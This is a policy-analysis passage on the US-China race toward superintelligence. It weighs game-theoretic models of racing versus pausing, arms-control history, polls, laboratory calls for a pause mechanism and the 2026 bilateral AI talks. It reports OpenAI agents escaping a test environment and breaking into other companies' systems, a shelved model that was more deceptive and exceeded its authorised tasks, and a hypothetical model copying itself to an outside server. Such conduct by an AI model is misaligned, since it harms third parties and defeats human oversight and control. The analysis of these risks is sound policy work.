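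Dario Amodei argued in January 2026 that humanity can overcome the risks of powerful AI. By September he was calling for a slower pace. The two positions are compatible if control is achievable but takes time. Someone who holds both can remain in the race because the prize looks real and the danger manageable, while asking everyone to slow down because the danger looks unmanageable if development moves too fast.

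If AI is a normal technology, the prize and the danger are smaller. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would bring dominance even if AI became extremely powerful. If AI improved in numbered steps, a country at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29, and a follower can stay close by stealing models or training its own on the leader's outputs. They also cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think AI is unlikely to produce military dominance quickly. An army still needs large numbers of drones and other weapons, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software.

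AI's rapid progress in mathematics and programming during 2026 is evidence against slow growth in its abilities, but weaker evidence about how fast armies and firms will adopt it. Someone who expects slow adoption has little reason to accept serious risks to be first, but may also see little need for a treaty. This belief can therefore reduce racing without making governments keener to coordinate.

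### Why racing might defeat its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the assumptions used to justify a race, which are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. It argues that if these assumptions are true, a race would be extremely dangerous, even for the winner.

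The first danger is war, because a rival would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. A government could avoid this if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, but then they would not be racing, so it would have no need to race. It could try to work in secret, but that would be hard with a project that needed huge data centres. Or its rivals might not attack because they thought they could win the race. In that case the race would be close, and the leader would have no spare time for safety.

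Spying makes the leader's choice worse. If rivals can steal its research, it cannot keep the advantage it paid for, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack.

A country that avoided war would still have to control the AI it had built. Winning the race is so valuable on the assumption that the AI could defeat every army in the world. Such an AI could also defeat its owner's army, so losing control of it would be disastrous. Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumption makes loss of control more likely. Only very fast progress is likely to produce a decisive advantage, because slow progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. But fast progress would leave researchers little time to replace safeguards designed for weaker systems.

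If the AI stayed under human control, the few people who controlled it would gain the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign governments, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

Katzke and Futerman are more convincing about how bad a loss of control would be than about how likely it is. They take no position on the overall probability, and good alignment methods might keep working even if AI improved quickly. Their example shows that a dangerous race can be a government's best choice. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back, and it considers domination by China as bad as human extinction. It then faces a 10% chance of the worst outcome if it builds superintelligence and a 20%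 chance if it holds back, so it builds.

If an agreement reduced the chance of China building superintelligence from 20% to 5%, holding back would become the safer choice, even though the technology itself would be no safer. This is why Katzke and Futerman see the race as a problem of trust. They also think verification could be far from perfect and still be enough, because both sides would lose so much by racing.

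Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion by revising a table of one country's payoffs. They start with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind and change one number at each step of their argument.

| Step in the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is more dangerous than its supporters think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
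| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The second row reflects five ways AI could cause a catastrophe. A misaligned AI could seize power, or people could misuse one that obeyed them. A rival might start a war to avoid defeat. Many smaller disruptions could add up to a collapse, or people could gradually hand over power to AI through decisions that each seemed sensible. Solving alignment would directly remove only the danger of a misaligned AI. If each of the five independently had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 23%.

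A race also makes safety research less useful. Much of this research aims to detect dangerous behaviour, which helps only if the developer can stop after finding it. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. These points weaken the hope that rapid progress will also solve the alignment problem.

In the third row, the payoff for racing alone falls because a lead may not bring dominance. A sudden intelligence explosion might produce a larger lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, which would leave it with no strategic advantage.

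The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes. In the third row, a country loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back and gains by racing if its rival races, so even slight suspicion would lead it to race. Only the last row is a coordination game, in which a country with these payoffs should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than 67% likely to be racing. The difference comes from the expected benefits of cooperation, such as shared safety research and less risk of war. Someone who thinks a country racing alone might also lose control could lower the payoff for racing alone in the second row from 4 to below 3, which would make that row a coordination game too.

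### When the danger outweighs the prize

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, including Aguirre (2026), calculate how bad a loss of control would have to be before governments preferred to pause. In their model, two countries each choose whether to race or pause. If superintelligence stays under control, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when W is 1. Both countries lose C if superintelligence is uncontrolled.

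In the model, C is how much worse losing control is than losing the race, which has a value of zero. If C is 0, the two outcomes are equally bad. If W is 1 and C is 5, the difference between losing control and losing the race is five times as large as the difference between losing the race and winning it.

If a country races and wins, it keeps control with probability s. Roussel and colleagues set s at 0.85, so a winner that raced has a 15% risk of losing control, while one that paused has none. Racing also makes a country more likely to win, by an amount that depends on σ, the uncertainty about the technology. At σ = 0.1, two equally capable countries have an even chance of winning if both race or both pause, but a country that races against one that pauses wins about 82% of the time.

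For equally capable countries, write r for the risk from racing, or 1 − s. A joint pause is stable if

C ≥ (W/2r)(1 − e^(−r/σ)) − 1

and a joint race is stable if

C ≤ ((1 − r)W/2r)(e^(r/σ) − 1) − 1

With W = 1, r = 0.15 and σ = 0.1, these limits are about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, only racing is stable. Between the limits, racing and pausing are both stable, as in a coordination game. Above 8.9, only pausing is stable. The next table gives one country's expected payoff at three values of C.

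| Choices | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The country races, its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |
| The country pauses, its rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |

When C is 1, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. When C is 5, it prefers to pause if its rival pauses, but to race if its rival races, because pausing would then mean losing. When C is 10, it should pause even if its rival races.

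In RAND's model, by contrast, a greater shared danger never persuades a country to stop while its rival continues. In this model, unlike RAND's, a country that pauses still has an 18% chance of beating a racing rival and building superintelligence safely. That lowers the chance of disaster from 15% to about 12%, and if C is large enough, the reduction is worth more than the lost chance of victory.

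"Pause" is therefore a misleading name. If both countries pause, one of them still wins the full prize, so they are running a slower, perfectly safe race. A moratorium under which nobody builds superintelligence would be harder to sustain. Suppose each country valued such a moratorium at 0.5, halfway between winning and losing, and a country that broke it was certain to win. The moratorium would then be stable only if C was above 2.3 instead of 1.6. There would also be no value of C above which a country would do better to stop while its rival raced, because it would be certain to lose and would still face the same 15% risk of disaster.

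The 15% risk is also an assumption. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which many AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, but they acknowledge great uncertainty. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the limits.

| Assumptions | Only racing is stable below | Only pausing is stable above |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, 15% risk, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
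| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More technological uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 5% risk | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 30% risk | 0.6 | 21.3 |

Greater uncertainty about the technology weakens the incentive to cut corners, because doing so is less certain to bring victory. A higher risk makes a joint pause easier to sustain, but it makes pausing alone much harder because, in the model, safety slows development. A country that takes twice the risk therefore also gains a greater advantage over a careful rival.

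Better safety methods can therefore make a joint pause harder to sustain. If they reduced the chance that a race ends in disaster from 15% to 5%, C would have to reach 2.9 rather than 1.6 before a joint pause was stable. The runaway-power view takes the opposite extreme, that racing is certain to end in lost control. If that were true, pausing would be the better choice in this model at any C above 0, whatever the rival did.

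When one country is ahead, the two countries have reason to stop racing at different values of C. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both made the same choice, it should pause once C exceeds about 1.4, even if its rival keeps racing. The weaker country should keep racing until C reaches about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best chance of winning. Between those values, the leader slows down and the follower does not, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". A large lead therefore does not necessarily make the whole race safe.

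### Why fear of losing control may not stop a race

C reflects a government's opinion of the danger as much as the danger itself, and, as in RAND's game, one government that thinks the danger is small can keep both racing. A worried country facing an equally capable rival that was certain to race would stop alone only if it estimated C at more than 8.9.

Some people consider defeat as bad as extinction. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from *Superintelligence Strategy* that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind, much as some people in the Cold War said "better dead than Red". In Roussel's model, that attitude means a C of 0 or less when the winner takes everything. In Katzke and Futerman's example, domination and extinction are also equally bad, which helps to explain why the United States goes ahead.

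Others have made the opposite judgement. Katzke and Futerman recall that the physicist Arthur Compton, discussing whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. For someone like Compton, C is very large. A belief that AI may escape will therefore restrain people who share his priorities more than people who fear a particular enemy most.

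Leaders may also think the danger is too remote to affect their decisions. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction. That might make a preventive war less likely, but it would also make governments slower to protect themselves against AI that escapes human control. A 2020 survey they cite found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, and the leaders of several dismissed safety concerns.

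The number of projects matters because the least worried developer can decide for everyone. Suppose an AI design is too dangerous to build, and each of ten laboratories has an independent 5% chance of mistakenly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is then about 40%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It can produce a disaster even if every laboratory accepts that AI might escape human control and tries to prevent that.

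Fear of losing control can become a reason to race, through the "saviour premium" that comes from thinking oneself safer than a rival. Suppose an official cares only about preventing a loss of control, and expects a 10% risk of it if the home country builds superintelligence first and a 30% risk if a rival does. The official also thinks the first to build it could stop everyone else from doing so. By these estimates, building it is the safer choice if the rival would otherwise have more than a one-in-three chance of succeeding.

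Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and negotiate safety rules afterwards rests on similar reasoning. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan works only if China doesn't attack before the United States succeeds or resist American terms afterwards. They also doubt that an American government would use part of its lead to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner hopes. They argue that the Trump administration has made dominance its aim and shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned.

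The argument is strongest when the rival is certain to build superintelligence soon and really is more reckless. It is weaker when the rival is undecided, because one country's sprint could persuade the other to start its own, increasing the danger the first sprint was supposed to prevent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that there was not yet a true race to AGI, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved freely between countries.

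A few people would not regard the loss of human control as a catastrophe. Thorstad notes an argument that humanity's successors might be wiser and more numerous than people, so a future without people need not be bad. He mentions this as one way to resist the usual conclusion but does not rely on it. Someone who accepted the argument might give C a value close to zero, or even welcome a runaway AI. Governments that put national survival first are unlikely to agree, but a founder or investor who did could keep a project going after rivals had stopped out of fear. Convincing that person that AI will escape human control would not make them stop, because they do not think escape would be bad.

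### Sharing the gains

The incentive to race also shrinks if losing becomes less damaging. Reducing the damage can work even on people who remain confident that AI can be controlled, because it doesn't require persuading them otherwise.

Some of the benefits may spread without an agreement. If a new medicine or cheaper energy reached the loser too, W would fall even though the winner gave nothing up. At W = 0.7, a joint pause becomes stable at a C of 0.8 instead of 1.6. If the loser could expect more than about 61% of what the winner got, a joint pause would be stable even at C = 0.

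Countries could also agree to divide the prize. Suppose the winner had to give the loser a quarter of a fixed prize, so that winning was worth 0.75 and losing 0.25. With the other assumptions unchanged, the limits in Roussel and colleagues' model would fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.5 and 4.2. Two governments that put C at 1 would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma, and restraint could hold if they trusted each other.

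The winner would have to keep its promise to share after it no longer needed the loser's cooperation. A country with a decisive strategic advantage could keep everything for itself. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help countries make binding commitments, but that help might come too late to prevent a race to build it.

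Sharing is more credible if it begins before anyone has won. A leading country could give others access to its AI services, or let them own part of the data centres that run them. If some of those data centres were on the partners' own territory, the leader could not easily take them back. But this would also give the partners the means to catch up. The ability to disarm an opponent is harder to share than income or medical technology, so a government preoccupied with military power would hesitate to make such an offer.

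Sharing the winner's wealth would ease a commercial race more than a military one. In a military race, the loser mainly fears being at the winner's mercy, and a share of the income would not remove that fear. Rivals would also need limits on what the winner could do with its AI, and some way to enforce them.

Sharing safety research is less demanding than a broader agreement, and Rendall and colleagues think it might succeed even if such agreements failed, because it would improve the chance that whoever deployed superintelligence first knew how to align it. A government confident of its own control would still benefit if its rival made fewer mistakes. The research could weaken the case for a pause by making racing look safer, but it would also protect both countries if they raced anyway. On the runaway-power view, it would help only if it produced a way to keep control, because otherwise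 the AI would keep everything and the countries would have nothing to divide.

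## Whether growing fear of AI has changed behaviour

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a government that is afraid enough of losing control of AI will pause even if its rival keeps racing. In 2026, AI executives, more than a thousand of their employees and the presidents of both countries spoke publicly about the danger, which gave some indication of whether real governments and companies behave this way. Earlier attempts to control nuclear and biological weapons help show how much weight to give these statements, because governments then also feared weapons they were competing to build.

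### What fear achieved with nuclear and biological weapons

In June 1946, less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines, and have wide powers of inspection. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted countries to ban and destroy the weapons first and then work out the controls.

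In 1946, the United States and the Soviet Union both knew what the bomb could do, and both said they wanted to abolish it. But Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the United States still had a monopoly, and Gromyko's would have ended the monopoly before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. The United States also tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, during the talks. A UN commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition kept it from going further. A halt to AI development would raise a similar problem of timing, because China would have to accept a freeze while it was behind.

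In an April conversation published by The Singju Post (2026), Tristan Harris offered a more hopeful precedent, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on the American Midwest. About 100 million Americans watched it. President Ronald Reagan saw it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". According to Harris, the White House later told the director that the film had helped make possible Reagan's 1986 summit in Reykjavik with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Harris thinks people will restrain AI either after a disaster comparable to Chernobyl or because they see clearly where the technology is heading, and he hopes films can help them see it.

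The director, Nicholas Meyer, has called the story of the White House message a myth, and the events after the broadcast do not support a simple account either. Three days later, new American missiles began arriving in West Germany, and Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on weapons of that type. Talks resumed in 1985, in the month Gorbachev took power. The Reykjavik summit later ended without agreement because Reagan would not confine his missile defence programme to the laboratory.

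Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty in December 1987, after Gorbachev stopped making it conditional on limits to missile defence. It banned all their countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. Inspectors from each country watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice and kept a permanent watch outside a missile plant in the other country. Fear of nuclear war may well have made both men want a deal, but that fear was decades old, while Gorbachev's different priorities and his willingness to let foreigners inspect Soviet bases were new. Each side also kept thousands of other warheads, so it had little to gain by cheating.

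President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, partly because such weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then banned them, but it provided for hardly any checking and no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and signed it, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

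Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons programme who later moved to the United States, recalled believing that the Americans were cheating too. Soviet leaders feared disease as much as anyone, but without inspections they could not confirm that the American programme had ended. Soviet citizens also could not easily expose their own country's programme. The Biological Weapons Convention survived this violation, probably because secret biological weapons did not let the Soviet Union dominate a country with nuclear weapons. If a secret AI programme could bring dominance, an AI treaty with equally weak checks would be much more fragile.

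### Experiments and polls

Survey experiments can show whether a warning changes people's minds. Researchers randomly assign participants to read different messages, then ask them all the same questions, so any consistent difference in the answers comes from the messages.

In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) used two experiments to study Americans' opposition to autonomous weapons. Participants became significantly more willing to support developing these weapons when they learned that other countries or armed groups might do so. People who dislike a technology may therefore still support building it if someone presents its development as a race.

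Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, tested how arguments about China affected the policy views of 2,000 American adults in 2018. One group read an article urging the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. A second read a warning that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, and a third read the same warning with an appeal to common humanity. A control group read no article. Everyone then rated a policy of investing more in military AI to avoid falling behind China and a policy of cooperating with China even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

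The articles had little effect on people's preferences, but those who read the warning about war rated cooperation above military investment. The other groups rated the two about equally. Many people saw no conflict between the policies and supported both. A politician could therefore satisfy much of the public by promising both talks with China and a faster military programme.

Warnings about extinction seem to make people more worried. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 participants. Headlines about AI as a threat to humanity made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms such as bias and disinformation. Participants were still more worried about present harms than about catastrophe. The experiments measured concern straight after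 people read a headline, and did not test whether worried people later vote, buy or invest differently. They also did not test executives or officials, who decide how fast to build AI.

Polls have no comparison group, so they can show what people think but not what persuaded them. The Pew Research Center found that 37% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in 2021, compared with 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2025. Most of the increase therefore came around the arrival of ChatGPT, before the years of fastest growth in AI spending. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed development, while 9% put speed first.

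The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, polled 2,000 American adults that autumn and found that 64% wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI, either at all or until it was proven safe. Horowitz's results suggest that support might fall if the question also mentioned a Chinese programme. Even so, a politician who wanted to slow AI down would have many voters to appeal to.

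### From a pause mechanism to "Pacing the Frontier"

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI, according to Axios. It disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of its code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic wanted the option to pause later and did not propose an immediate pause.

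Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes some of the laws he wants in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares advanced AI models with aeroplanes, which have to pass safety tests before they carry passengers. A qualified outsider would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei adds that AI might come to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes, perhaps soon, and would then need stricter rules, but he does not want to write them yet.

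In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into other companies' systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. A week after OpenAI disclosed this, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The first signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories warned that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools.

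The statement did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option to pause later, with a third party to check that everyone complied.

The break-in alarmed many people, including Sam Altman, who called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and it probably brought the statement more signatures and attention. But the idea already had supporters. Anthropic had made its own proposal almost seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and concern about AI that builds its successors was already growing in the laboratories.

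The employees gave up very little by signing, and all of them could go on building AI the next day. The statement still had some value if the race is a coordination game. Before July, an executive at OpenAI could only guess what senior people at Meta thought about pacing. Afterwards, each side knew the other's views, and knew that the other side knew theirs. This is the common knowledge Harris hoped for, though it covered what people wanted, not what their companies would do.

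### Did the leading companies want protection?

Amodei's September proposal to pace frontier AI development went further than a request for tools. It also raised the suspicion, common in China, that the leading companies wanted to protect their lead.

Whether pacing would protect the leaders depends on its design. If only the most advanced laboratories had to wait for safety research, their followers would catch up. If every developer had to progress at the same rate, the ranking would not change, and the followers would have good reason to object. Compulsory testing could also favour the leaders, because a fixed cost is harder for a small company to bear. An audit costing $20 million would hardly matter to a company that has just sold $81 billion of shares, but it could ruin a start-up with $50 million. The computing threshold in Amodei's essay would exempt most start-ups of that size, but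 a richer newcomer trying to overtake Anthropic would have to pass the same tests as Anthropic.

A confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress is better evidence of what the company would accept. Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would have needed no licence, and that the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In his essay, Amodei had wanted evaluators to be either a government agency or private bodies that the government authorised and inspected, and he had not limited the power to block models to imminent catastrophes. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Safety advocates called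 the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

A company that sincerely wanted strong rules might still offer a weaker bill to win votes, so the difference does not prove that Amodei's warnings were a pretence. Fear and self-interest can also lead an executive to support the same rules. If he believes that the race is dangerous and that his own company is the most careful in it, he will sincerely favour rules that keep it ahead. Accepting a limit that let rivals catch up would be much stronger evidence of fear, but no leading laboratory had done so by December.

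### A model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI came closest to giving something up when, after internal tests, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's alignment standards. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

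OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. At the pace METR measured, the length of the tasks AI can complete grows by roughly a fifth each month, so a company that releases a model a month late faces noticeably stronger competition.

The delay was nevertheless short. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) notes that OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, ranked it among the best available. OpenAI had withheld one product and remained among the leading developers, and a laboratory can continue research on its next product while withholding another.

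Fear of a global catastrophe is also only one possible motive for caution. Customers do not want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI had good reason to avoid another incident so soon after July. On 16 November, California sued the company over the break-in, alleging that better safeguards would have prevented it. A company expecting such lawsuits would have become more careful even if nobody there worried about superintelligence.

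### The talks between the United States and China

The talks between American and Chinese officials in autumn 2026 revived and extended an effort that predated that year's alarms about AI. Officials from the two countries had met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, and that November President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

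Chinese and US talks on AI began as part of trade consultations before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes them as "candid, in-depth and constructive". After the visit, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. In *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the date as November.

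The White House announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese State Council's announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still calls it AI. The governments described even an agreement on a name differently, so they would have to be much more precise about any rules they expected each other to obey.

Neither the U.S. nor China defined an incident. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) found it unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

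China's negotiators apparently wanted to settle such questions in November. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, described a possible agenda in 华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, citing people involved in the talks. The two sides would first work out which risks count as major and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what to do if a country failed to report one. Yuyuan Tantian also supported bringing more countries into the discussion.

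Those definitions matter because a channel can create suspicion as well as reduce it. Suppose a Chinese model copies itself to an outside server, and its developer treats this as an ordinary software fault. American intelligence then discovers the copy and considers it a serious escape. The Chinese government has broken no rule it recognises, but American officials will think it concealed an emergency.

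The American government set limits on the dialogue from the start. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, as saying that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) adds that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development.

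Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. He said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that by late November neither side had explained how this would work. Keeping people involved could mean that a general approves each target, or only that a general approves a whole campaign that AI has planned.

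The Chinese account of the meeting is more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asks both countries to guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Trump calls for cooperation on superintelligence, along with farm products and energy. Xinhua does not mention a specific agreement on military AI.

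It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place as a separate session. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may regard the leaders' conversation as the exchange. But five days after that meeting, Caixin, a Chinese business publication, still reported that the next round was set for November. By 5 December, neither government appeared to have announced a separate session, a definition of a serious incident or an exchange of testing methods. The understanding on military AI was the only specific result either had made public.

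That understanding requires little of either country. Commanders have their own reasons to keep control of their weapons, and neither government has to delay a model, share a secret or admit an inspector. Bessent said that it had "nothing to do with competition". The two governments were able to agree on it partly because it did not restrict the race for better AI.

### What Chinese officials say about racing and control

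Chinese statements have expressed both fear of uncontrolled AI, as in the *Qiushi* warning and Xi's words in Shenzhen, and suspicion of American proposals to slow it down. In late September, shortly after a government spokesman complained of "fear-mongering", China called the new dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

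A country that is behind can fear losing control of AI and still reject a slowdown that would keep it behind, much as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb in 1946. Xi's formula also has a domestic meaning, since the Communist Party wants AI to stay under its own control as well as under human control.

China's government also objects to describing the two countries as rivals in a race. In the Chinese account of the September summit, Xi and Trump agreed that their countries should use their strengths instead of guarding against each other. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Paraná, 2026), a guest commentary in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, argues much as Harris does that talk of a race can help to create one. American export controls encourage China to make its own chips, and Chinese progress then persuades Washington that it needs tighter controls.

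The argument suits China, because a government that accepted it would probably relax its export controls. The Five-Year Plan's drive for self-reliance shows that Chinese officials have not treated it as a reason to stop competing themselves.

### The White House Accord and Britain's proposal

Trump's public position changed several times within ten weeks. On 14 September he called the fear that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Two weeks later he had agreed to the dialogue with China and signed a safety accord with AI companies. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of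 robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). He then announced "joint guardrails" with China.

Trump may have become more worried about AI during those weeks. But he was also preparing for a summit, fighting a midterm election and hearing from companies that wanted predictable rules, and any of these could explain his softer tone. His one consistent public position is that the United States must stay ahead of China.

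Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September. The accord uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

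If every leading American laboratory pays for auditors under the Accord, none of them loses ground to the others by doing so, as a company might if it made the same promise alone. But such auditors check whether a company follows its own procedures, and nothing announced so far limits how capable a model may be or how fast a company may develop the next one. The Accord is also voluntary, so a company could leave when it became inconvenient, and no Chinese developer has joined.

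Britain has proposed a broader agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham warns that AI may soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction, and calls on countries to agree that people must always keep control of it. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants to use that position to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

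The G20 is a sensible place to seek an agreement because it includes both the United States and China. But the American government has asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan, and Kratsios has promised to reject any "globalist scheme of control". Washington may therefore sign a compact only if it consists of principles. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee called for such a law in September (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). So far, the British government has responded to its alarm by proposing talks and postponing a law that could bind companies.

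### Spending, releases and binding limits

Companies did not spend less as these warnings accumulated. In October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest more for 2026 than they had planned in January. They might have raised their plans further if nobody had feared AI, but they attributed the changes to supply and demand, not to the danger of AI.

Releases did not slow across the industry either. On 18 November, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Anthropic, which had started the campaign for a pause mechanism in June, released several new models between then and December. METR's measurements of what AI can do also show no sign of a slowdown.

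Comparing Google and OpenAI helps separate the effect of general fear from that of more specific pressures. Senior people at both companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", and both had read the same news in July. OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the break-in, paused a training run and shelved a model, while Google sped up. Two companies are too few to prove anything, and Google's models may simply have passed their tests. But the pattern is what one would expect if companies respond more to harm they will have to answer for than to a danger everyone shares.

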